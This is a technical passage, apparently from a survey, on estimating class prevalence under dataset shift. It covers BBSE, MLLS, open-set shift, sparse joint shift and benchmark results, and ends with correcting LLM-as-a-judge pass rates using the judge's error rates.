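| Prevalence | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 88.0% | 85.5% |

The first column keeps the source's error rates. The second keeps the source's probability that a patient is positive, which is 47.1% if the patient is flagged and 2.4% if not. Both columns have 24% of patients flagged, so another million unlabelled patients would not help tell which is correct.

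Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x) for the target. In their example, two normally distributed classes mix in new proportions, and the same data give one error rate under label shift and another under covariate shift. The two rates differ for nearly every classifier. The paper claims they differ for all classifiers, but there is always a threshold at which the differences on either side cancel.

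### How changed error rates bias BBSE

Let A be the matrix of source rates p_s(ŷ|y), and suppose the target's rates are A + D instead. If q is the list of true target prevalences, the target's prediction shares are (A + D)q. BBSE still inverts A, so it gives

q̂ = A⁻¹(A + D) q = q + A⁻¹D q

The second term is the bias. With two classes, let t and f be the source's catch rate and false alarm rate, t′ and f′ the target's, and π the true prevalence. Then

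bias = [ (t′ − t) π + (f′ − f)(1 − π) ] / (t − f)

Suppose prevalence has risen to 20%, but many of the new patients have a variant that the classifier recognises less well, so the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The classifier flags 20% of the target, and BBSE gives a prevalence of 14.3%. Now suppose prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The classifier flags 21.5%, and BBSE gives 16.4%, wrongly indicating that prevalence has risen.

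When a condition is rare, changes among healthy patients cause most of the bias. At a prevalence of 10%, each one-point rise in the false alarm rate raises the estimate by 1.3 points, while each one-point drop in the catch rate lowers it by only 0.14. A weak classifier magnifies the bias just as it magnifies noise. If it flagged 30% of positives and 20% of negatives, the same five-point rise in false alarms would raise the estimate to 55%. More data don't reduce the bias. With 100,000 target patients and known source error rates, the 95% margin around the incorrect estimate of 16.4% would be only 0.4 points.

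Correcting with a wrong estimate can be worse than leaving the probabilities uncorrected. After the scanner change, 37% of flagged patients are truly positive. The uncorrected probability for these patients is 47%, and rescaling with BBSE's weights raises it to 61%.

Even with the true weights, reweighting can give the wrong accuracy, because it also assumes that the classifier performs as well within each class as it did before the drift. In the example with the variant, the true weights give an estimated accuracy of 88%, but the actual accuracy is 84%.

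### When MLLS makes a different error

If the flag is the classifier's only output, MLLS gives the same wrong answers as BBSE in these examples. With a more detailed output, the two can disagree. Suppose the classifier gives strong and weak flags, at these rates in the source:

| | Strong flag | Weak flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Negatives | 1% | 9% | 90% |

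The totals are the same as before, and the calibrated probabilities of being positive are 87%, 20% and 2.4%. The next table gives the prevalence each method would estimate from unlimited data. Hard BBSE counts all flags alike, while soft BBSE and MLLS use the three probabilities.

| What changed | True prevalence | Hard BBSE | Soft BBSE | MLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate falls to 60%, fewer strong flags | 20% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
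| Catch rate falls to 60%, fewer weak flags | 20% | 14.3% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| False alarms rise to 15%, extra flags are strong | 10% | 16.4% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| False alarms rise to 15%, extra flags are weak | 10% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 11.7% |

A strong flag is 60 times as common among positives as among negatives, but a weak flag is only about twice as common. Extra weak flags therefore hardly change the MLLS estimate, while extra strong flags distort it slightly more than they distort the hard BBSE estimate. Within each row, all three estimates err in the same direction, and no method is always safer. Soft BBSE stays close to MLLS, so most of the difference between MLLS and hard BBSE comes from the extra detail in the classifier's soft output.

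MLLS still gives the right prevalence under one change that biases both versions of BBSE. Outputs can become more or less common within both classes, as long as each output remains equally strong evidence for the positive class. Tasche calls this an "invariant density ratio" shift, and label shift is a special case of it.

Suppose a new hospital sees more borderline patients, both sick and healthy. Positives now get strong flags 42% of the time, weak flags 40% and no flag 18%. For negatives, the rates are 0.7%, 18% and 81.3%. The ratio of the positive rate to the negative rate is almost unchanged at each flag level. At a true prevalence of 20%, MLLS estimates 20%, hard BBSE 30.5% and soft BBSE 17.5%. A real change is unlikely to preserve the ratios this closely.

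### A class that the source never contained

If a new disease appears in the target, neither BBSE nor MLLS has a class for it, so both divide its patients among the known classes. Let ε be the new disease's share of the target, r the rate at which the classifier flags it, and π the prevalence of the old disease among everyone else. BBSE then gives

(1 − ε) π + ε (r − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a tenth of the target patients have the new disease, and a tenth of the others have the old one. If the classifier flags 80% of the patients with the new disease, BBSE counts all of that group as positive and estimates that 19% of the target patients have the old disease. If the classifier flags 10% of the group, BBSE counts the whole group as healthy and estimates 9%. If it flags the whole group, BBSE counts each member as 1.29 positives and estimates 21.9%. MLLS would then estimate 24.1% if all the flags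 were strong, but 12.4% if all were weak.

Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, treats such cases as contamination and asks how badly they can distort MLLS's estimate of the proportions among the known classes. Leaving out constants, and assuming that the classifier's probabilities are exact, the bound is

(error)² ≤ ε + k log(n/k) / n

where k is the number of known classes and n the number of target cases. It holds whatever the contaminating cases look like, so a few strange inputs can't move the estimate arbitrarily far. But it limits the squared error, so contamination of 1% could still allow an error of around 10 percentage points, multiplied by a constant that depends on how well separated the classes are.

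With two classes, the sampling term is about 1.2% for 1,000 target cases and about 0.02% for 100,000. Contamination of 1% may therefore make little difference in a small study but be the main source of error in a large one.

In the running example, the BBSE formula also limits how much each new patient can change the estimate, because each counts as between −0.14 and 1.29 positives. With the weak classifier, the range is −2 to 8. In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study the case in which one new class appears and the others keep their p(x|y), and they also estimate the new class's share.

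### Subgroups and hidden causes

The mix of cases within a class can also change. Suppose two thirds of the source's positives have type A of a disease, which the classifier catches 95% of the time, and one third have type B, which it catches 50% of the time. The overall catch rate is 80%, as before. Prevalence then doubles to 20%. If all the additional patients have type B, the catch rate falls to 65% and BBSE estimates prevalence at 15.7%. If they all have type A, the catch rate rises to 87.5% and the estimate is 22.1%.

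This would be ordinary label shift if A and B had separate labels and the classifier could tell them apart. When they share one label, MLLS also gives a wrong estimate, because it too assumes that the mix within each class is fixed. The difference between its error and BBSE's depends on whether the missed patients would have received strong or weak flags.

Lipton and colleagues point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label. Smoking could be such a variable, because it can cause disease and change how healthy lungs look on an X-ray. Suppose 23 of every 100 source patients smoke. Of these smokers, 5 have the disease, as do 5 of the 77 non-smokers. The classifier detects 80% of the disease cases in both groups, but it wrongly flags 30% of healthy smokers and 5% of healthy non-smokers, or 10% of all healthy patients.

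Now the share of smokers doubles to 46%, while the risk in each group stays the same. True prevalence rises to 13.5%, but the classifier flags 24.1% of patients and BBSE estimates 20.2%. BBSE counts every extra flag as extra disease, although many come from healthy smokers. MLLS makes the same error if those smokers get strong flags, and a smaller one if they mostly get weak flags. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) models a related situation in which the labels and a few features shift together.

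Lipton and colleagues add that label shift can still be a good approximation when samples are limited. That is reasonable if the bias is small compared with the sampling error, but here the bias is nearly 7 points.

### New equipment and new definitions

A change in how a hospital records its inputs can alter the classifier's error rates on both classes. In an extreme case, a faulty scanner produces images unrelated to the patient's health, but the classifier's outputs happen to have the same overall distribution as in the source. BBSE and MLLS would then both return the source prevalence, 10%, whatever the true prevalence in the target is.

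A damaged sensor often changes p(y|x) as well as p(x), although researchers sometimes describe it as an example of covariate shift. If a new scanner darkens every image, an image that used to come from a sick patient may now come from a healthy one. Covariate shift methods assume that p(y|x) stays fixed, so they would not be safe either.

BBSE and MLLS can't detect concept shift when the inputs don't change. Suppose doctors start diagnosing milder cases, so that 15% of the same patients count as positive instead of 10%. The X-rays and the classifier's outputs are the same, so both methods still estimate 10%.

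### An experiment with product reviews

Most experiments on estimating class proportions create label shift by resampling whole classes. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, also tested other kinds of shift, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. In most tests, they counted four- and five-star reviews as positive and one- and two-star reviews as negative, and left out three-star reviews. Each method used logistic regression trained on the words of 5,000 reviews, and estimated the share of positives in test samples of about 500 reviews.

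They compared six methods. Two of them, the raw count of positive predictions and the average predicted probability, make no correction. Three others are hard BBSE, soft BBSE and EM, which they call ACC, PACC and SLD. The sixth, DyS, sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and finds the mixture of positives and negatives that best reproduces the test sample's histogram.

González and colleagues created label shift by varying the share of positive reviews in the training and test data, and what they call global covariate shift by varying the mix of books and electronics. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of positives, in percentage points. The label shift column averages the results for shifts of 50 points in either direction. In the other columns, half of the training reviews were positive.

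| Method | Label shift of 50 points | Same mix of products, still 50% positive | Electronics to books, still 50% positive | Books to electronics, still 50% positive | Electronics to books, now 75% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 16.7 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| Average probability | 16.1 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| Hard BBSE | 8.8 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 22.5 |
| Soft BBSE | 3.9 | 1.6 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 19.0 |
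| DyS | 2.9 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 18.8 |
| EM | 2.7 | 1.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 | 23.6 |

EM was the most accurate method under label shift, but its error was 20 points when the data changed from electronics to books, even though the true share of positives stayed the same. Averaging the probabilities without any correction gave a third of that error. Hard BBSE's largest errors under label shift came from training sets with only 2% positives or 2% negatives, where the estimated error rates were unreliable.

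Smaller changes in the product mix did much less harm. When the share of books differed by 50 points between training and test, and positives rose from 50% to 75%, EM's error was 2 to 3 points, compared with about 11 for the average probability. González and colleagues conclude that EM and soft BBSE are preferable when the covariates and the prevalence both change. Their design favours this conclusion, because they set the prevalence by sampling positive and negative reviews separately. This produces label shift, which changes p(y|x), so part of the change was what EM corrects for. And EM was the worst of the six methods after a complete switch from electronics to books.

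They also changed the size of one subgroup within a class. Two thirds of the positive training reviews were about books and one third about electronics, and these proportions were reversed for negative reviews. In the test samples, they added or removed only positive book reviews, so the share of positives ranged from 25% to 75%. BBSE, DyS and EM did worse than under a label shift of the same size, while the two uncorrected methods did better.

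The improvement was a coincidence. Uncorrected methods tend to overestimate the share of positives when positives become rarer, but most of the remaining positives were electronics reviews, which the classifier recognised less often, and this lowered the estimate. When positives became more common, most were book reviews, which the classifier recognised more often, and this offset the usual underestimate.

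To test concept shift, González and colleagues used equal numbers of reviews with each star rating and moved the cut-off for "positive" between training and test. Moving it by one star changes the true share of positives by 20 percentage points without changing any review, so even a perfect estimate under the old definition would be wrong by 20 points. All six methods had larger errors when the cut-off moved further.

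Every method tested did markedly worse when the class-conditional distributions changed. The experiment covers one kind of text, one type of classifier and only two classes, so the exact errors won't carry over to hospitals. Still, it qualifies the advice of Lipton and colleagues that BBSE is "one of the first things to try" even without label shift. Soft BBSE greatly improved on the raw count when prevalence had changed and the other changes were moderate, but it did slightly worse than the raw count when only the products changed.

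### Why covariate shift needs more than a flag

Under covariate shift, estimating prevalence from the classifier's flags alone usually fails, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows why. The 13.1% above was such an estimate, made by applying the source's rates of 47.1% and 2.4% to flagged and unflagged patients. BBSE also uses only the flags, which is safe under label shift.

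If covariate shift holds for the outputs of the earlier classifier with strong and weak flags, the chance of being positive stays at 87% for a strong flag, 20% for a weak one and 2.4% for none. The true prevalence is then 11.2% if the additional flags in the target are all weak and 15.9% if they are all strong. The simple rule gives 13.1% in both cases because it assumes that the mix of strong and weak flags among flagged patients hasn't changed.

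In general, the chance that a flagged target patient is positive is

p_t(y | flagged) = Σ_x p(y|x) p_t(x | flagged)

where the sum runs over the flagged inputs. Covariate shift fixes p(y|x), but the mixture of inputs among flagged patients can change, and the left-hand side changes with it. Under label shift, p(ŷ|y) stays fixed for any classifier, as in the derivation of BBSE. One can therefore discard any amount of detail from the inputs and the remaining information will still follow label shift, though the estimate may become noisier.

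Tasche gives an example with two classes and a single numeric input. In the source, negatives have a mean of 0 and positives a mean of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of cases are positive. The target inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a slightly larger standard deviation. Under covariate shift, the true target prevalence is then about 76%. With a classifier that flags every input more than 50% likely to be positive, the simple rule would estimate 63%, and no other threshold gives the right answer. On the same target, BBSE would give an impossible 155%, and MLLS would stop at 100%.

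The paper's main theorem is that a summary of the input preserves covariate shift for every target whose inputs could also occur in the source if and only if it is *sufficient*, meaning that it predicts the label in the source as well as the full input does. The exact probability p_s(y|x) is sufficient, but a yes-or-no flag is not sufficient if the input includes a continuous measurement related to the label, because the true probability then takes more than two values.

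Calibration alone does not make a summary sufficient. The figures of 47.1% and 2.4% are perfectly calibrated on the source, but under covariate shift they are no longer accurate once the mix of flagged patients changes.

The standard remedy is to estimate p(y|x) from the full input and average it over the target. González and colleagues' results fit this advice, since the average probability had the lowest error when only the mix of products changed. But its error rose from 0.9 to about 6 points when the products changed completely. A likely reason, given by Tasche, is that the target may contain many inputs that were rare in the source, for which the estimated probabilities are least reliable.

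Tasche also suggests probing as an alternative, which trains many classifiers with different relative penalties for misses and false alarms and averages their counts. This replaces the single flag with a finely graded score that approximates p(y|x), but nobody had thoroughly tested it for estimating prevalence at the time.

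## Can one tell whether label shift holds, and what helps when it holds only roughly?

Unlabelled target data can sometimes refute label shift, but they can't confirm it. BBSE barely tests the assumption. With k classes, it fits k unknown class proportions to k prediction shares, so it can usually find an exact fit whatever has changed. In the running example, any flagged share between 10% and 80% corresponds to a possible prevalence, and only a share outside that range gives an impossible one.

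Summarizing each input in more detail gives more equations than unknowns, and the extra equations can be used to test for label shift. In the earlier example, a new scanner adds weak flags among healthy patients, so MLLS estimates a prevalence of 11.7% instead of 10%. Under label shift with that estimated prevalence, 10.3% of patients would have weak flags, but 14.6% of the target patients do. If the source rates are known and label shift holds, a sample of 1,000 patients would fit this poorly less than once in 100,000 times. With 100 patients, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the problem only about 30% of the time.

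### The kernel check

Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general check in an appendix. If label shift holds and the weights are right, the reweighted source cases should have the same distribution of inputs as the target. The check measures how far apart the two distributions are:

gap = ‖ (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(y_i) k(φ(x_i), ·) − (1/m) Σ_j k(φ(x′_j), ·) ‖²

The first sum runs over the n labelled source cases and the second over the m target cases. The function φ reduces each input to a summary, and the kernel k measures how similar two summaries are. Each sum therefore measures how much of the data lies near a given point.

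The gap is never exactly zero in finite samples. Lipton and colleagues compare it with the sampling error, which depends on n, m and the error in the estimated weights, but they give no exact threshold and don't try the check in their experiments. One could find a threshold by simulation, drawing artificial target sets from held-out source data in the estimated class proportions, so that label shift holds by construction. For each set, one would estimate the weights afresh and compute the gap. A real gap larger than 95% of the simulated gaps is evidence against label shift.

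The choice of φ determines what the check can detect. If φ is the top prediction, BBSE's weights make the gap zero no matter what has changed. If φ keeps the whole image, the check also reacts to harmless changes, such as slightly darker images that the classifier handles equally well. The vector of predicted probabilities is a reasonable compromise, because BBSE and MLLS use no other information about the target inputs.

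The check misses some violations whatever φ we choose. Suppose 20% of the target patients are ill, but a quarter of the ill have a new variant whose X-rays look just like those of healthy people. The target images are then a mixture of 15% old positives and 85% old negatives. BBSE and MLLS both estimate 15%, and the reweighted source images match the target images exactly. The check also misses the earlier change in the diagnostic definition. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that without a way to check the assumption, nobody can predict how well a method will perform on a given data set.

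### Invariance in a learned representation

Even when label shift fails for the raw inputs, it may hold for some representation of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that p(z|y) stays fixed for some representation z = g(x), a condition called generalized label shift. For example, images of handwritten digits may look different in two collections, while the contours of a 7 are much the same in both. Under generalized label shift, BBSE's equation, w = C⁻¹μ, holds for any classifier that uses only z.

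The difficulty is finding a useful representation, since even a constant satisfies the condition. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that under generalized label shift, the reweighted source must match the target in z. They prove the converse under the further assumption that the representation separates the classes perfectly in both source and target. One can't check that assumption without target labels either.

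Their result also explains a failure of domain-adversarial training, a popular method that trains a network to produce features from which a second network can't distinguish source from target. If 10% of the source and 20% of the target are positive, and the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier built on them must label the same share of each as positive, so its error rates on the two must add up to at least 10 percentage points. The remedy is to match the target to the *reweighted* source, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues re-estimate the weights after every pass through the data.

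One test of this used Visda, where the source images are synthetic and the target images real, after discarding 70% of the source images in half of the classes. Accuracy rose from 52.9% with ordinary adversarial training to 60.2%, and the true weights would have given 62.1%. These figures are somewhat too high because they are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training, and nobody could identify that point without target labels. They also don't prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones during training.

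*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) applies the same idea with several labelled sources, solving BBSE's equation between each source and the target. With several sources, one can partly test the assumption by checking whether p(z|y) is the same in all of them, though it could still differ in the target.

### When a few features change too

Under sparse joint shift, the joint distribution of the label and a small set of features can change in any way, as long as the distribution of the remaining features given the label and that set stays the same. The weight then depends on the features in that set as well as the label.

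In the smoking example, BBSE estimated a prevalence of 20.2% instead of the true 13.5% when the share of smokers doubled. If the hospital records who smokes, it can apply BBSE separately to each group, using that group's own false alarm rate. This gives 21.7% for smokers and 6.5% for non-smokers, which average to the correct 13.5% when weighted by group size. The drawback is that each group has fewer cases, and the method can't correct for a feature that nobody recorded.

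The problem is harder when one doesn't know which features changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proposes SEES, a method that searches for weights that depend on only a few features and make the source inputs match the target's. The solution is unique if, for every candidate set of changed features, the remaining features still distinguish the classes, in the sense of linear independence. This condition rules out cases where more than half of the features may have changed.

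In a test on COVID-19 data, 40% of both younger and older people were positive in the source. In the target, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people were. A positive younger person therefore needs a weight of 1.25 and a positive older person a weight of 2, but BBSE must give both the same weight. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, BBSE 26.3, and KLIEP, a covariate shift method, 1.6.

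That test used shifts constructed to match what SEES assumes, so the real shifts, between American states or between years, are more informative. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, in the estimated change in accuracy.

| Data | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
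| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version of SEES beat BBSE on all three, but the discrete version was slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data. SEES also does slightly worse than BBSE when only the labels shift, and its error tends to grow as more features change.

*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) compares this assumption with factorizable joint shift, which lets all the features change but keeps the ratios between the class densities fixed up to constant factors. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses SEES as one of its baselines in several tests, including one where the positive rate rises from 20% to 50% and one feature also changes.

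### A new class

Open-set label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed for every known class but lets one new class appear in the target. Garg and colleagues show that the target's class proportions can be determined only if some region of inputs is free of the new class and still distinguishes the known ones. That condition isn't enough by itself, but it becomes enough if each known class also has some inputs that no other class produces, or if the new class never overlaps with the known ones.

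Inputs that belong to only one class make estimation simple. Suppose 30% of the source cases of class A get a score above 0.95, and no cases of any other class do. If 6% of the target scores above 0.95, class A must make up 6/30, or 20%, of the target, whatever else is in it. One could estimate the share of every known class this way and attribute the remainder to a new class, but the errors add up. On CIFAR-100, a method of this kind misestimated the new class's share by 30 percentage points.

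PULSE, the method Garg and colleagues propose, uses these estimates only for the proportions of the known classes relative to one another. It resamples the source to match them, then trains a single classifier to separate the resampled source from whatever is new in the target. This reduced the error on CIFAR-100 to 8 points, although a simpler classifier trained to tell source from target had an error of 5. On CIFAR-10, PULSE classified 86.1% of target images correctly, compared with 67.1% for the unadapted classifier and 70.4% for the best of five earlier methods for new classes. PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven data sets, but in these experiments p(x|y) for the known classes was the same in source and target. PULSE also needs a range of scores that contains almost only one class, and can fail where no such range exists.

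### Stray inputs

Contamination is a less orderly problem, because the stray inputs may have nothing in common with one another. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, study it with a general method that describes each input by a list of features Φ. It looks for the class proportions q that minimise

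‖ Σ_y q(y) Φ_s(y) − Φ_t ‖²

where Φ_s(y) is the average of the features over source class y and Φ_t is their average over the target. If Φ records the predicted class, this is BBSE with non-negative proportions. If Φ comes from a kernel, it is kernel mean matching.

The "soft" version lets the proportions add up to less than 1, to allow for inputs that belong to no known class. Suppose the target contains 18% class A, 72% class B and 10% inputs from neither, and the average feature vectors of the three groups are at right angles, with those of A and B equally long. The soft version returns 18% and 72%, the correct ratio of 1 to 4. The ordinary version requires the proportions to add up to 1, so it adds 5 points to each class and returns 23% and 77%.

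A Gaussian kernel comes close to this ideal when the stray inputs are far from everything in the source, because their similarity to every source case is then almost zero. BBSE lacks this protection because its summary assigns every input to a known class. Contamination that resembles a known class distorts the kernel method's estimates too. Lecestre notes that the guarantee covers only a specific type of contamination, unlike the bound for MLLS.

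Dussap and colleagues also make kernel mean matching practical for larger samples by approximating the kernel with random Fourier features. These represent each input as a fixed list of numbers, so the method no longer has to compare every pair of cases.

### RLSbench

Each of these relaxed assumptions specifies precisely what may change, but real changes seldom fit one of them exactly. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) therefore tested what happens when class proportions change a lot and the appearance of each class changes somewhat, in whatever way it happens to change in the data. They used 14 data sets of images, text and tables, including satellite photographs from different years and tumour images from different hospitals. They resampled the target classes to create 560 source-target pairs, and trained more than 30,000 models with 13 adaptation methods.

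Most popular adaptation methods improved on the unadapted classifier when the class proportions stayed about the same. Under the most severe shift in proportions (a Dirichlet shift with alpha at 0.5), all of them except Noisy Student tended to do worse than the unadapted classifier on the image data. The failures included methods that don't use adversarial training, so the explanation above about matching feature distributions covers only part of the problem.

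To remedy this, Garg and colleagues resample both the source and the target before each pass through the data so that all classes are equally common, using the classifier's current predictions in place of labels for the target. If these predictions are good enough, the class proportions match and the adaptation method only has to correct for the change in appearance. After training, they estimate the target's real proportions with RLLS, MLLS or the average prediction, and rescale the classifier's probabilities to match.

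This correction often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the proportions shifted a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they had not shifted. Rescaling slightly hurt a few methods when the shift was small. The corrected methods also did better than those designed for this setting, including the reweighted adversarial training of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which often had lower accuracy than the unadapted classifier under severe shifts.

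No combination was best in every case. For images, the best choice was FixMatch, which trains a classifier on its own confident predictions. For text, it was a reweighted classifier trained on source data without an adversary, and for tables, it was conditional adversarial training, each with the corrections that apply to it. On images and tables, first adapting the classifier to changes in appearance also improved the estimates of the class proportions used to correct for prevalence.

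Using target labels to decide when to stop training changed results by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data. Gains of that size may therefore be illusory in papers that use target labels to choose the best epoch. Garg and colleagues also found that how well the estimators worked depended on how p(x|y) had changed, and they left a mathematical account of this to future work.

### What a few target labels add

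A random sample of labelled target patients measures prevalence directly, with no assumption about the shift. With 100 labelled patients and a true prevalence of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. BBSE with 1,000 unlabelled patients and known classifier error rates has a standard error of 1.9 points. This is as good as labelling about 430 patients, but only if label shift holds.

One can also combine the two. If a hospital labels 100 of its 1,000 target patients at random, it can estimate what fraction of flagged and of unflagged patients are positive, then apply those rates to all 1,000. In the running example this reduces the standard error from 4 to 3.1 points, and the estimate remains valid under any kind of shift. If the labelled patients are instead separate groups of confirmed positives and negatives, they can still provide new catch and false alarm rates for BBSE, as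 long as each group is representative of its class.

Using labels only to check the assumption is less efficient than using them to measure prevalence directly. In the earlier example of a scanner that causes more false alarms, BBSE estimates a prevalence of 16.4% instead of 10%. Detecting the higher false alarm rate with 80% probability takes about 350 randomly chosen labelled patients. The same labels would measure prevalence with a margin of about 3 points, about half of BBSE's 6.4-point error.

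Labels often arrive one at a time, as diagnoses do. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses them to test a correction proposed in advance, perhaps from a regulator's specification or expert knowledge. "Anytime-valid" means that the error guarantee holds even if one checks the result after every new label. The test can confirm that the correction is consistent with the data, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift. The paper still recommends methods such as BBSE for that.

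### Population changes and faulty data

Sometimes the best evidence is outside the data set. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because users listen less, in which case cancellations rise, or because a program fails to match users with their listening records, in which case users are as loyal as before. The two cases can look identical in the model's inputs but call for different responses.

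Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and a mixture of the two, then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. Importance weighting, based here on the inputs rather than the classes, assumes that the population has changed, while optimal transport, as they use it, assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What happened | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
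|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When its assumption was wrong, each method did worse than assuming no change, and both did worse when the two causes occurred together. Leest and colleagues therefore monitor the data pipeline, for example by recording whether each match succeeded. They reproduce the observed faults on labelled reference data and also account for the population change. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which used real data with simulated faults. The approach works only for the parts of the pipeline that someone monitors.

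The same approach could correct BBSE's estimate. Suppose a fault blanks the images of a random half of the target patients, and the classifier never flags a blank image. At a true prevalence of 20%, it flags 12% of the target patients, and BBSE with the old error rates estimates a prevalence of 2.9%. If the hospital knows about the fault, it can also blank a random half of its labelled source images. The catch rate then falls to 40% and the false alarm rate to 5%, and BBSE estimates (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 20%.

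## How is the same correction used when one language model grades another?

Developers often test a language model on thousands of open-ended questions, too many for people to grade, so they have a second language model, the judge, mark each answer as pass or fail. They report the share that passes as the score. This score is again the raw count of flags, with the judge as the classifier and good and bad answers as the two classes.

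Suppose people have graded a set of answers, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It then passes 62% of a new model's answers. The two-class BBSE formula gives a true rate of

(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Among 100 answers, it fails 6 good ones and passes 8 bad ones. The mistakes don't cancel for a weaker model. If the judge passes 34% of that model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.34 − 0.20)/0.70, or 20%. Of every 100 answers, the judge passes 16 of the 80 bad ones and fails only 2 of the 20 good ones, so nearly half of the passes are mistakes. The raw scores also understate the gap between the two models, which is 28 points before correction and 40 after.

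Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They write it as the Rogan-Gladen formula, where sensitivity here is the share of good answers the judge passes and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. They also extend the correction to more than two grades.

Some judges are so lenient that their raw scores mean little. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* tested 14 models as judges and found that they recognised over 96% of valid outputs but caught less than 25% of invalid ones. At exactly those rates, a model with no valid outputs would score 75% and a perfect one 96%. These scores can be corrected, but each percentage point of error in the raw score becomes almost 5 points in the corrected score.

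### Margins of error and the choice of labels

Let p be the judge's pass rate on n new answers, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. If people have graded m₁ good and m₀ bad answers to measure q₁ and q₀, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula after adding a few imaginary passes and fails to the counts, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. In the example, with 1,000 new answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% margin is about 8 points for the stronger model and 10 for the weaker one. Even with unlimited new answers, the stronger model's margin would only fall to 6.7 points.

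The margin is larger for the weaker model because most of its answers are bad, so an error in q₀ matters more. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the labels unequally, using the approximate rule

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) √[ (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) ]

For the weaker model, this means 147 bad answers and 53 good ones, which cuts the margin from 10 points to 8.8. A pilot of, say, 10 answers of each kind gives the rough values of q₀ and q₁ that the rule needs. The rule is easiest to follow with answers that people have already graded, since otherwise nobody knows in advance which ones are good.

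In simulations with a judge that passed 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

Other methods use the same two error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model meets a required standard, with a guaranteed limit on false positives. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into a maximum likelihood estimate.

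### Results on human votes

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. They estimated each model's win rate using 10% of the votes as labels, and repeated the test with 100 random splits. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. Its 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits.

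The correction did not always improve the ranking of the models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave exactly the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the correction added noise to a ranking that was already mostly right. When 40% of the votes were used as labels, the corrected ranking was right more often than the raw one (75% against 61%).

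If the judge had the same error rates on every model's answers, the correction could not change the models' order, because a higher pass rate would always give a higher corrected rate. Lee and colleagues must therefore have estimated the error rates separately for each model, from votes on its own answers. Their test shows that the correction works when the votes are on answers from the model being evaluated, but it does not show that error rates measured on old models apply to a new one.

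Reuse is the main reason to prefer the correction, because people could otherwise grade some of the new answers directly. In the example, even if the judge grades unlimited answers, the correction needs about as many human labels as direct grading to reach the same precision for the stronger model, and almost twice as many for the weaker one. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct grading, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

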